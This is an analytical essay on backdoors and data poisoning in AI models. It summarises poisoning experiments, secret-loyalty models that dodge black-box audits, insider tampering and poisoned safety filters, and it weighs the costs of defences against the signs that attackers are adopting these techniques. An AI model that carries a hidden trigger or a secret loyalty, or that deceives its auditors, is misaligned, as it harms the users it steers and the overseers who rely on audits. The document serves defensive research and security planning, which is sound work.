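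Poisoned training data might be hard to spot. Banerjee describes an experiment on "subliminal learning", in which researchers told a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The effect occurs only if both models started from the same base model, so a successor trained from scratch should be safe from it, but an updated version of the same model might not be.

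But when many people use a model, somebody is more likely to notice a payload that appears by mistake. An attacker would therefore want a very narrow trigger, which usually means fewer victims.

AISLE trained a backdoor into five open-weight coding models that made them add a harmless line whenever they edited the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on a large share of the world's servers. Each model added the line in all 613 kernel tests and in none of the 328 other tests, and the training cost about $30. The trigger covers only one project, but a security flaw inserted the same way could affect a huge number of computers if the project's reviewers missed it.

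### States and insiders

Banerjee and Aarne consider governments the most likely attackers, partly because they have the resources for methods that criminals would not bother with. But governments also have reasons to hold back. An attack on an American company could bring retaliation if someone traced it, and a government may not want to use up one of the unpublished software flaws it keeps for breaking into well-protected systems.

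Employees are also a concern because they can read a developer's data filters and write poisoned text designed to pass them. An outsider can post poisoned text on the web and hope that a developer collects it, but can't see those filters. Poisoning the data for post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into a useful assistant, usually takes inside help because most of that data is private. An employee with permission to overwrite the weights could edit the model directly, which is why Zeng and colleagues tell developers of closed models to guard against insiders too.

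Senior executives are particularly hard to guard against because, as Banerjee points out, they can bypass security and monitoring requirements. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends strict controls on access to the training pipeline, with no exemption for executives. It also warns that an insider could tamper with the monitoring. In one experiment it cites, 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter.

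### Theft and tampering

Much of the security work on frontier models aims to protect confidentiality, which means stopping thieves from copying the weights. Protecting integrity means making sure nobody has secretly changed the model, its training data or the systems that train and run it. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the research organisation RAND has produced a detailed framework for preventing theft, but nobody has produced an equivalent for tampering.

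Some measures help against both theft and tampering, such as limiting which employees can access the weights. But a thief has to get an enormous file out of the company unnoticed, while someone using Lazarus might change only seven neurons. After a theft, the developer's customers are still using a sound model. A developer that gives its weights away has no reason to fear theft, but tampering could still harm the people who use its model.

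Signed records can expose a swapped or edited model but not poisoned data, because the developer trained and signed the poisoned model. To catch poisoned data, Banerjee suggests running the whole training set through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, since the poisoned examples may contain the trigger. This would take a lot of computing, and it works only if nobody could have altered the stored data after training.

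### Secret loyalties

Most of the backdoors described so far have one fixed payload. Banerjee and others worry more about secret loyalties. A model has a secret loyalty if someone deliberately trained it to advance the interests of a particular person, company or government (the principal) without telling its users or auditors.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* classifies these loyalties by how often they become active and how freely the model chooses what to do. An ordinary backdoor, with a fixed trigger and payload, is at one extreme. At the other, the model looks for chances to help its principal in every conversation and decides how to do so. That kind of loyalty has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor in the sense used here.

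The broad version is still hypothetical. Banerjee thinks it would become most dangerous once models can train their successors on their own, because a loyal model could then pass on its loyalty. The attacker would also have to stop later training from erasing the loyalty, and developers keep training frontier models even after release. *Secretly Loyal AIs* argued in 2025 that a secret loyalty in Claude 4 Opus would have gained an attacker nothing valuable, because the model wasn't capable enough to use it. This argument is less reassuring now because newer models do more of their developers' research.

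In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage users towards extreme and harmful acts, but only if the user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit one particular politician. The models did this in about 70% of the matching conversations, compared with at most 2.5% of conversations where the user did not hold extreme views and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

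Lamerton and Roger then tested whether an auditor who could only talk to the models would notice the loyalty. With five standard questioning techniques, an auditor who didn't know which politician to ask about never found it. When the auditor knew the name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts.

Even that low rate is useful to an auditor, who can ask many times, because the models without the loyalty never gave such an answer. Banerjee estimates that only about 25 principals are a high priority to check, or perhaps 500 to 2,000 more if the list includes every insider with access to training. A developer could therefore question a model about each of them at length. But when Lamerton and Roger diluted the poison with additional harmless data, direct questions succeeded in at most 3% of attempts and the other techniques never succeeded, although the loyalty still appeared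 in 55.5% to 64.5% of matching conversations.

Checking the training data worked better. A language model that rated how concerning sample conversations were picked out poisoned ones even when they were a small share of the data, though it made more mistakes then. An outside auditor rarely has that data, but the developer does. The attack also needed much more poisoned data than an ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger. In each diluted run, the model was trained on poisoned examples about 48,000 times, compared with fewer than 1,000 for the ordinary backdoor. An attacker without inside help would struggle to supply that much.

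### The 250-document experiment

Without an insider, the main way to plant a backdoor in a frontier model is to post poisoned text on the web. Researchers used to assume that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a test of this assumption.

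Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish.

With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more of them. One hundred documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of that text would have had to supply about 620 times as much.

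A backdoor that only makes a model output gibberish could make it useless on pages that contain the trigger, but it can't steal a password. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure whether the backdoor worked without training the model further, and they did not test whether it would survive post-training. In a related experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

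The researchers also tested a more harmful backdoor at the fine-tuning stage, training an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with dangerous requests when it saw a trigger. Again, the attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But outsiders usually can't reach a frontier developer's fine-tuning data.

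Anthropic said nobody knew whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also thought that knowing the exact number of documents needed would not help attackers much, because their main difficulty was getting their text into the training data at all.

### Harmful payloads and later training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested both a harmful payload and whether the backdoor survived post-training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. Then they put each model through three stages of clean post-training to make it an agent that writes computer commands. The payload was a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server.

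The trigger was a file path containing the name of an AI company. Such a path could appear naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker would not have to plant anything at the time of the attack. After all the post-training, the largest model produced the malicious command on 92.7% of test prompts, the middle one on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of characters instead, the largest model produced the command on only 10.5%.

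These figures are higher than an ordinary attack success rate would be, because Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. A result of 92.7% is compatible with the command appearing in only about 8% of attempts on average. An attack with that rate could still succeed against an agent that encounters the trigger many times a day.

The style of the poisoned documents made a big difference. The largest model's figure was 92.7% when the documents stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as if describing how a system worked, but 3.2% when they showed sample conversations with the bad behaviour. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrites a habit of responding more easily than a false belief. Developers who filter only for suspicious conversations would miss the more effective poison.

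The attack needed far more than 250 documents to work this well. The 0.1% amounts to roughly 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, which together contained about as much text as the 250 longer documents in the gibberish experiment. The largest model then produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% in the matching run with the full amount. They ran this test only once, with the weaker trigger, so nobody knows how few documents the stronger trigger would need.

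Could an outsider get this much text into a training set? Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing so through comments on web pages. They put poisoned comments into archived pages and ran the pages through filters that developers of open models use. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the poisoned comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. The chance of success on a random page is therefore

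0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try nearly 200,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. Most of those pages have no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 times. Getting 500,000 documents in would take more than 12 million comments. The real numbers are probably higher, because the simulation had no moderators to delete spam. The comments averaged 38 words, much shorter than the documents in either poisoning experiment.

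Graf and colleagues also found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after fine-tuning, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. The poison Graf and colleagues used made models favour one company over a rival. About 40% of the effect survived in a model with 65 million parameters, and less than 15% in one with 709 million. The two teams planted different behaviours. They also trained their models differently: Graf and colleagues gave larger models more text, while Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Frontier models are far larger than any of these, so extending either trend to them is mostly guesswork.

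### Arguments against a special standard

Sceptics can object that no attacker is publicly known to have backdoored a frontier model. Banerjee and Aarne say, however, that a researcher called Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek's R1 by planting text in public code repositories, and that the backdoor switched off the model's safeguards. But Pliny co-wrote the account they cite, and Banerjee had said in an earlier essay that he knew of no evidence that Pliny was secretly poisoning repositories. At most, this was a researcher's stunt with no known victims.

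The essay describes a similar effect in xAI's Grok 4 as an accident. The model had trained on so many of Pliny's public posts about evading safeguards that a short prompt could remove its safeguards. This suggests that public text can create something like a backdoor in a model that people use, even without an attack. The lack of confirmed attacks is also harder to interpret for closed models, because only the developer can inspect the weights.

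Developers control their pipelines more tightly than a model hub, which accepts files from strangers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview has sections on monitoring training data and on testing part of that monitoring with staged attacks. Anthropic's risk reports also assess the dangers of code backdoors and of poisoned training data for future models. However, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, notes in its review of one report that Anthropic defines sabotage risk in terms of "autonomous actions". These assessments address a model that misbehaves by itself, not a bribed employee.

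Anthropic does not present its controls as complete. It expects backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch", according to NDTV. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later admitted its first risk report had overlooked the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. It raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low, and said it now considered other unknown gaps more likely. Although the gap involved missing safety filters rather than poisoned data, the oversight is worrying because developers use human feedback in training.

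Another objection is that a government with a bribed engineer would gain more from theft than from a backdoor. The engineer could copy the weights or the company's research, and the government would then have its own frontier model without waiting for a trigger to appear. Theft is probably the better use of a spy for most purposes, but a stolen model gives no influence over the code that a rival country's companies write or the advice its officials receive. The objection is a good reason to expect theft before tampering, though the same engineer may be able to do both.

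The argument from scale can also justify almost any expense. Suppose someone values the loss from a backdoored frontier model at $10 trillion. If the chance of that loss is 1 in 10,000 each year, it would be worth spending up to $1 billion a year to remove the risk, and the limit rises to $100 billion if the chance is 1 in 100. Nobody can measure the probability, so whoever picks the number effectively sets the budget. The same reasoning would support enormous spending to prevent weight theft and to stop models from going wrong without any attacker, and no developer can afford all of it.

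One reply is that a scanner that misses the backdoor is useless however high the stakes. And if several dangers could each cause a comparable catastrophe, the size of the loss doesn't help a developer choose between them, so the developer should look for whatever reduces the combined risk most for the money. Requiring a second person to approve any change to the weights does much better on this test than a detector for one published attack, because it hinders outside attackers, dishonest employees and misbehaving models.

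Banerjee also suggests a stopping point for developers, which is to make secret loyalties hard enough to install, and the consequences of discovery bad enough, that a rational attacker wouldn't try. It would be hard to tell when a developer had reached that point, especially against governments, which Banerjee admits are hard to prosecute or keep out of a network. Still, this goal is more limited than eliminating every possible backdoor. It supports stricter rules for frontier developers on who can change weights and training data, even without a confirmed attack, but it doesn't support buying every defence that researchers propose.

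## What preparation costs and which defenders should pay

Sceptics assume that money spent defending against backdoors seen only in research is taken from defences against phishing or stolen passwords. That depends on how fixed the budget is and whether the backdoor defence has other uses.

### Whether backdoors take money from real threats

Security budgets seem close to fixed. In a survey of 500 American security executives by the advisory firm IANS, 55% had kept their budgets flat or cut them, the second year in a row that a majority had done so (Muncaster, 2026, *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*). Overall spending rose 5%, after 4% the year before (Jones, 2026, *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*).

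Sixty-nine percent of the executives named AI as a use for new money, more than named any other use. Some of that money pays for AI that helps security teams do their work but doesn't protect the company's own AI systems.

Reports on AI security spending conflict. Netskope (2026), which sells AI security products, reported that 90% of organisations had raised their AI security spending this year, nearly a third of them by more than 25%. But Chris Schueler, who heads a security services company, said he had asked every security chief he met over three months what extra budget they had received to secure AI, and that "not one" had received any (Alspach, 2026, *Cyderes CEO*).

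The IANS and Netskope figures could both be roughly right if companies are paying for AI security by cutting something else. If the two surveys had covered the same companies, at least 45% of them would have raised AI security spending while their total budget stayed flat or fell. The samples differ, so the 45% is only a rough indication, but sceptics worry about this kind of displacement.

Little of this money seems to go on defending against backdoors, though. According to The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets*, big companies plan to spend much more on monitoring how employees use AI and on AI models that find vulnerabilities. Zeltser and a colleague surveyed more than 300 security professionals, who most often secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had and least often with products made specifically for AI security (*My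 Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, 2026). There appear to be no public figures for spending on backdoor defences alone, but it is very unlikely to be large enough to leave other defences short of money. The sceptics' point works better as a warning about what would happen if companies bought everything on offer.

Staff time may be scarcer than money. In a Netskope survey, 34% of respondents said the biggest barrier to AI security was pressure to adopt AI faster than security could follow, and 25% said it was a lack of skills. An analyst who spends a week examining a suspicious model has less time for other work, such as investigating suspicious logins.

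### Three groups of measures

The measures people recommend against backdoors differ a great deal in what else they do and what they cost.

| Group | Measures | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | Known sources, signed files, limited agent permissions, logs of commands and network calls | Staff time, some inconvenience |
| Backdoor-specific | Scanning weights, comparing a model with its declared base, testing with planted backdoors | Specialists, false alarms, computing |
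| Attention only | Reading the research, adding a question to supplier reviews | A few hours |

Zeng and colleagues built the backdoor in the Lazarus paper and had every reason to take it seriously, so their ten recommendations are a useful test of this division. Five are for model hubs and vendors, which should audit weights with frontier AI agents, compare models with their declared base, test agent platforms against backdoored models, show each model's origin and audit status before download, and warn users that an audit guarantees nothing. The other five are for companies and users, who should know where their models come from, limit what agents may do, log what they do, approve consequential actions, and treat audits as evidence rather than guarantees.

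Zeng and colleagues recommend all three backdoor-specific measures for hubs and vendors. They ask an ordinary company to get audit evidence from its vendor rather than scan weights itself, and most of their other recommendations for such a company would be good advice even if model backdoors did not exist.

The general measures already help against real attacks. Checking a model's source would have helped against the fake OpenAI release. That release was downloaded 200,000 times, which supports Zeng and colleagues' remark that "popularity is not evidence of safety". Limited permissions help against prompt injection. Signatures are less dependable, since the Miasma worm's packages carried valid ones, but they do catch files changed after signing.

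Many companies have not got this far. TechInformed reports a survey by the security company Check Point in which 45% of organisations had documented AI security policies but only 14% actively enforced and audited them. Zeltser found that agents' credentials were among respondents' biggest worries but also among the AI assets least likely to have their own security control. A company in this position would probably gain more from securing its agents' credentials than from any scanner.

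Official advice also emphasises general measures. In March 2026, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from seven other countries, including the American NSA, published revised guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. It recommends file formats that can't run code, which it says rarely have significant downsides, and a register of the model versions that an organisation has tested and approved. It also recommends regular performance tests, but these would miss a good backdoor because they wouldn't include its trigger, just as the customer's clean photographs didn't include the stop-sign sticker.

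NCSC-NZ suggests considering model scanners but warns that their effectiveness "can be hard to verify". It says that training several models on different data and comparing them may not be practical for lower-risk uses. It also suggests pruning or compressing a model to disrupt anything hidden inside, though this often reduces performance. Pruning removes neurons that do little on normal text, and Lazarus hides in such neurons, but Zeng and colleagues caution that this does not establish that any given pruning rule would remove the payload.

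### What backdoor-specific measures really cost

Running a scanner can take little compute. Microsoft's February scanner needs no training and only runs the model forwards, as ordinary use does. Dealing with the results takes more work. Tanveer's scanner marked clean models as suspicious because it found anomalies in them but no harmful action that would explain them. A person then has to decide whether each anomaly matters, and few companies employ anyone who can. AI auditors don't remove this work, because they can't reliably confirm that a model is clean.

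Defences that change how a model is trained can require much more computation and engineering work. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) listed what eight research defences would require of an engineering team. One made training 3 to 12 times slower, another needed 1,000 models instead of one, and a third needed two additional models and 744 lines of custom code. They guessed that engineers outside major companies would not deploy such defences, and there is little evidence that they were wrong.

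Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a cheaper test in which engineers plant a backdoor themselves. They use an obvious trigger, covering perhaps 5% to 10% of each input, and raise the share of poisoned training examples until the model learns it. Models learn a trigger this large more easily than a realistic one, so a real attacker should need to poison at least as large a share. If that share is too low for comfort, the engineers can limit how much data any one contributor supplies, or look for training settings that make the model more resistant. In the experiments, better settings multiplied the required share by three to five with only a slight loss of accuracy.

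This fits into engineers' existing work, since they already try many settings. But it covers only poisoned training data, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov concentrated on classifiers. For large language models, the 250-document experiment suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, so a result given as a percentage could understate the risk as the dataset grows.

Testing an agent platform with a model known to be backdoored shows whether the permissions and logs around the model contain the damage. That may be more useful to know than whether a given model has a backdoor. The result also applies to an agent that has obeyed a prompt injection or made a bad mistake. Researchers have released hundreds of backdoored models, so a vendor does not need to build its own.

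The other worthwhile, low-effort measure in this group is comparing a model with its declared base. It needs only two files and a program, but it depends on the publisher declaring the right base.

### Measures that cost only attention

Reading the research takes a few hours a month, and adding a question to a supplier review takes almost no extra work. Zeng and colleagues suggest asking vendors for the base model, the modifications made to it and any audit evidence. NCSC-NZ suggests the blunter question of how the supplier makes sure that nobody has maliciously modified the model.

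A supplier can reply with mere reassurance, so the question is useful if somebody reads the answer and can refuse to buy. Organisations often have no such person. In Zeltser's survey, the security chief or central security leadership was mainly accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared the responsibility with no main owner, and another one in eight said nobody had settled who was responsible. SANS, which trains security staff, asked security leaders and practitioners the same question, and 50% of leaders but only 36% of practitioners reported a formal AI risk programme. Choosing an owner costs nothing and probably has to come first.

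### A rule for a single measure

A defender deciding whether to buy one measure can compare its yearly cost, C, with the loss it should avert. The defender should buy if

C < p × L × r,

where p is the yearly chance of the attack, L is the loss if it happens and r is the share of that loss the measure would avert. Dividing both sides by L × r gives the smallest p that justifies the purchase:

p > C / (L × r).

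Here are two invented examples:

| | Company | Frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly cost, C | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Loss, L | $5 million | $5 billion |
| Share averted, r | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smallest p that justifies it | 2% | 0.2% |

The developer's measure costs 100 times as much, but the loss it would prevent is 1,000 times as large, so the developer can justify it even if that loss is only a tenth as likely. This is the sensible part of the argument that frontier models need a different standard.

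The same $50,000 would also take a larger share of a small company's security budget than of a large company's. According to Jones, IANS found that security budgets range from about $1 million a year at companies with revenue of up to $100 million to more than $30 million at those with revenue above $10 billion. The measure would take about 5% of the smaller budget and less than 0.2% of the larger one.

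Most backdoor-specific measures probably have an r below 0.5. Boisvert and colleagues found that two guardrail models and one defence based on inspecting weights all failed to catch their backdoored agents. Microsoft's scanner may also do badly against triggers based on tone or topic. If r were 0.05, the company in the example would need a p above 20%.

General measures do better because they avert losses from several attacks at once, and the defender can add these up:

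C < p₁L₁r₁ + p₂L₂r₂ + …

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that limiting an agent's permissions costs $50,000 a year and that the chance of a damaging prompt injection is 10%. With the same L and r as before, the measure averts $250,000 a year in expected losses from prompt injection alone. It would be worth the cost even if the chance of a backdoor were zero, so the two sides have no reason to disagree about it.

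### What the rule leaves out

Nobody knows p, but the rule is still of some use because a defender need only judge whether p is above or below the threshold. If 10,000 companies like the one in the example each had a 2% annual chance of an attack, they would suffer about 200 attacks a year. If people found and publicly reported even one attack in 50, there would be about four reports a year, and the chance of a year with no reports would be only about 2%. There have been no public reports, so a 2% annual chance of an attack looks too high for a typical company at present.

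A lack of reports would be less surprising if all 200 attacks came from a single backdoored model. The lack of reports last year also doesn't establish the value of p for next year, and a company that gives a downloaded model access to valuable systems is not typical.

The frontier developer's threshold of 0.2% a year equals an average of one attack every 500 years. Nobody could tell from incident records whether the true chance is that high or ten times smaller, so the decision depends on judgement about motives and access.

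A measure can also pass the rule and still be a poor purchase. If the company thinks p is 3%, its $50,000 scanner would avert $75,000 a year and pass. But if the company has only $50,000, and login security would avert $400,000 a year for the same price, it should buy the login security. Most budgets are flat, so defenders will often face this choice and should rank measures by loss averted per dollar rather than test each one alone.

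The rule also leaves out the value of waiting. In a third invented case, the company must pay $350,000 up front for a system that lasts five years, with L and r as before. The company thinks p is equally likely to be 0.5% or 6%, and expects to learn which from next year's evidence.

- If it buys now, the system averts an average of $81,250 a year, for a gain of 5 × $81,250 − $350,000 = $56,250.
- If it waits, it buys only when p turns out to be 6%, and gains half of (4 × $150,000 − $350,000), or $125,000.

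Waiting is better even though the purchase passes the rule. The advantage of waiting mostly disappears if the company can rent the system for a year, because it can then cancel based on what it learns. Acting now is better when a defender would otherwise lose something it can't recover later, such as records of how a model was trained.

### Companies that use models

For most companies, this means adopting general security measures and giving backdoors a little attention. They should prefer official releases, keep credentials out of an agent's reach unless it needs them, and log what the agent does. Approving every action by hand would take a lot of staff time, and people would soon stop reading what they approve, so it makes sense to require approval only for actions such as sending data outside the company.

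A company that runs open-weight agents with valuable access has more reason to go further, particularly if it uses versions that strangers have altered. It could start by comparing each altered model with its declared base. It could also stop using altered models, which would fit NCSC-NZ's advice on trusted sources and cost less than any scanner.

### One scan by the hub or thousands by its users

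If 1,000 people download a model and each runs a two-hour audit, they use 2,000 hours of machine time, when the hub could have run the same audit once in two hours. Düzgün, a single outside researcher, scanned all of Hugging Face, which shows how well central checking can work when the check is simple.

Checking weights takes more computing time than checking templates. Auditing every repository with GGUF files for up to two hours each could take about 450,000 hours, or 19 days on 1,000 machines, and the hub would also have to audit new uploads. It could avoid most of this work by auditing a model only after its downloads passed a set number. An attacker could stay below that number, but would then reach few victims.

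Users still need some defenses of their own when a hub scans its models. As the November campaigns showed, an attacker can change a file after uploading it, and copies can remain on other sites, so users need to check that the file they run is the one the hub approved. Attackers can also test their models against a public scanner until they pass, and a model that a central scan misses exposes everyone who relies on that scan. Hubs also cannot limit what an agent may do on a customer's computer.

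The harder problem is that the hub pays for the scan while its users suffer the losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scan costs a hub $200,000 a year and saves 100,000 users an average of $5 each, or $500,000 in total. If the hub gains only $50,000 from a better reputation and fewer complaints, it has no reason to scan under the spending rule. False alarms make this worse because they annoy the uploaders a hub depends on. Hugging Face's and LM Studio's replies to the 2025 reports of poisoned templates fit this pattern.

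NCSC-NZ warns that unclear shared responsibilities can leave gaps, and recommends settling them in contracts. That works for a large customer, but someone who downloads a free model has no contract to negotiate. There are several other ways to pay:

- Publishers can declare the base model and sign their files. This costs them very little, and nobody else knows the answer as well.
- Hubs with business customers can charge them for audited models. Microsoft already offers malware scanning for high-visibility models on its Foundry platform, though not for every model and not, in that service, for backdoors in the weights.
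- Governments can fund research on detectors, since everyone benefits from a better one and no single company can capture much of the gain.
- Volunteers can do it, as Düzgün did, but nobody can rely on that.

If hubs charged for audits, hobbyists would get less protection than companies. But once a hub has audited a popular model for a paying customer, it can show everyone else the result at almost no cost. Hubs should probably scan every template, automatically compare each model with its declared base, and limit full audits of weights to the most popular models until false alarms are rarer.

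### Frontier developers

A frontier developer has the best case for paying for backdoor-specific measures because it has specialists, can test its defences by planting backdoors in its own models, and knows what the clean weights should be. Zeng and colleagues also want model developers to use frontier agents continually to look for new weaknesses. A frontier developer can do this most cheaply because it owns the agents.

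The developer may still spend too little, for the same reason as the hub. The $5 billion loss in the example includes harm to customers and to people who have never heard of the model. If the developer would bear only a tenth of that loss, its threshold rises from 0.2% to 2%, and the measure looks worthwhile to the developer only if an attack is fairly likely.

Large customers can correct some of this by asking for audit rights and evidence before they sign, as NCSC-NZ advises. A government that uses the model for sensitive work has the most bargaining power and probably the most to lose. It could reasonably pay part of the cost through its contracts, since the protection would also reach smaller customers who could not have negotiated it themselves.

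## Signs that a technique is moving into use

A security team that turns down a backdoor scanner this year can watch for seven signs that it should reconsider. The table lists them from early to late, and its last two columns give their status in early December 2026.

| Sign | Who could see it | How easily it misleads | Template-level backdoors | Weight-level backdoors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
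| Researchers release working tools | Anyone | Very easily | Yes | Yes |
| Public attack toolkits include the technique | Anyone who follows the toolkits | Easily, since testers use them too | None known | None known |
| Criminals offer or request it | Companies and police who watch the forums | Easily, since many offers are scams | None known | None known |
| Someone uploads what looks like a test | Hubs and outside scanners | Very easily, since researchers do this | Yes | Only by researchers, as far as anyone knows |
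| Attackers adjust files to avoid a scanner | Hubs and scanner makers | Less easily | Yes | None known |
| Investigators confirm a real case | Victims, hubs, security companies | Rarely, if a second laboratory agrees | Yes, mainly on one analysis | No |
| Unrelated groups repeat it | Hubs and security companies | Rarely, unless the groups are secretly one | Probably: two accounts in one week | No |

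The signs don't have to appear in this order. No toolkit or market offer is known to have preceded the November template attacks, so a defender who waited for each sign in turn would have been unprepared.

### Tools and toolkits

Public code for weight-level backdoors has existed since at least early 2025. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a coding model that its author trained over a weekend to insert backdoors into some of the code it writes. The author took the online demonstration down that March because of the cost, but left the code on GitHub. No known attack has followed in the 21 months since, whereas the first malicious copies of dependency confusion appeared after 21 days. The release of a tool is a poor guide to when attacks will begin.

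A tool deserves more attention if its method works on many models, as AISLE's Linux backdoor did across two kinds of architecture.

Once a technique is in a toolkit, people can use it without understanding the paper behind it. ARTEX, an AI agent built for hacking, is probably the toolkit to watch. *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes the security firm Check Point's findings on criminals who use it. According to ThreatRoundup, the agent that uploaded a fake Llama model in November was also an ARTEX agent, though it used ordinary malware.

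A technique's appearance in a toolkit may become a less useful sign. General-purpose AI agents can already edit a backdoor into a model when someone gives them a method, so attackers could adopt a technique that no toolkit lists.

### Criminal markets

Several companies watched criminal forums in 2026, and none of their published findings describes a trade in backdoored models. For *Dark AI* (2026), the Russian security company BI.ZONE analysed more than 7,400 posts about AI. Over 77% were about ways around the restrictions on public models, 22% were about uncensored models and about 1% were about automating attacks. These shares add up to roughly 100%, so backdoors can't be a big topic, but rounding could hide 30 posts about them, which would be only 0.4% of the total.

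Other reviews found similar demand. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes repackaged chatbots, stolen AI accounts and deepfake services. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* adds attack planners and a service that disguises malware. According to ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, most attackers want to get more out of existing models and tools because that is cheaper, faster and more reliable than building their own.

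If an offer of a backdoored model did appear, it might well be a fraud. Rapid7 warns that many criminal AI services are short-lived or deceptive. Evidence of customers would be more convincing than an advertisement. For the malware-disguising service, Trellix found a public review and a support dispute within five weeks, which suggests that people had used it.

Requests for help can be misleading too. BI.ZONE found developers looking for specialists to fine-tune models on malware source code. Those specialists could probably plant a backdoor as well, but the developers wanted a better assistant for criminals, not a backdoored model. The forums also reveal little about governments, because governments have their own specialists and no reason to advertise.

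### Test uploads and attempts to avoid scanners

In January 2025 ReversingLabs, a security company, reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that looked more like a proof of concept than a finished attack. Both contained code that would give an outsider control of a computer that loaded them. Hugging Face's scanner had missed them, probably because the uploader had compressed them in an unusual format.

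The files were also broken partway through. The scanner checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous code, but the software that loads models runs each instruction as it reads it. The harmful code came first, so it would run before the software reached the broken part. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and improved the scanner.

That was malware, not a model backdoor, but it shows why test uploads are hard to interpret, since researchers upload similar files. In *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits describes putting an undetected malicious file on Hugging Face to show how easily people could get around the scanners. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) also describes uploading working exploits, but with Hugging Face's prior permission. If every researcher got permission first, the hub could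 treat an unannounced test as much stronger evidence that a technique is moving into use.

A series of uploads is more informative than one odd file. After its first fake model, the ARTEX agent uploaded nine malformed repositories to see how the loading software would react. According to ThreatRoundup, it later uploaded a model without weights that avoided the usual scan for dangerous code. The agent was apparently learning from each attempt.

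The November trojan campaign included similar adjustments. Düzgün found that the attacker had added about half a megabyte of filler after one trojan, so a scanner that read only the end of the file would miss it.

Attackers adjusting their uploads to pass a hub's scans would be a sign of use, but this is unlikely to appear yet for weight-level backdoors because no hub is known to scan weights for them routinely. If a hub starts doing so, it should keep the models that only just pass and look for groups of uploads that get closer to passing each time.

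### How much a sign should count

The value of a sign depends on how much more often it appears when attackers are adopting a technique than when they aren't. Let a be the chance of seeing the sign if adoption is under way, and b the chance if it isn't. Then

odds of adoption after the sign = odds before × a / b.

Suppose a defender puts the chance that attackers will adopt a technique at 5%. If researchers release tools for 60% of the techniques that attackers adopt and 40% of those they don't, a new tool raises that chance only to about 7%. If outsiders adjust files to avoid a scanner for 20% of adopted techniques but only 1% of the others, evidence of such adjustments raises the chance to about 51%. These percentages are made up, but scanner avoidance is probably the stronger sign. A defender also shouldn't treat signs with a common cause, such as a paper's code and a toolkit that copies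 it, as independent evidence.

Acting on every paper is a bad rule. If 200 attack papers appear in a year and an analyst spends two days on each, just reading them takes nearly two full-time people, and most of the papers will barely change the odds of an attack.

Waiting for the first incident is a bad rule for a different reason, which is that the first reported campaign may come long after the first actual one. If people find and publicly report each separate campaign with probability d, the first one they report will on average be number 1/d. That is the 50th campaign at the 2% used earlier as an illustration, and the fifth at 20%. The delay matters more for edited weights than for chat templates, because anyone can read a chat template.

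### What to do at each stage

A graded response avoids both mistakes. Early signs are tools and toolkits; middle signs are market offers, test uploads and scanner avoidance; and late signs are confirmed or repeated cases.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company team | Make one person responsible for following the technique. List the downloaded models that have valuable access. | Compare those models with their declared bases. Take strangers' altered models off agents that can run commands. | Search for the affected files and their copies. Disconnect exposed agents, save the evidence and replace their passwords and keys. |
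| Model hub | Test current scanners against the released tool. Ask researchers to register test uploads. | Check popular and recently changed models. Share suspicious files with other hubs. | Scan every model the technique could affect, including derived versions. Warn people who downloaded them. |
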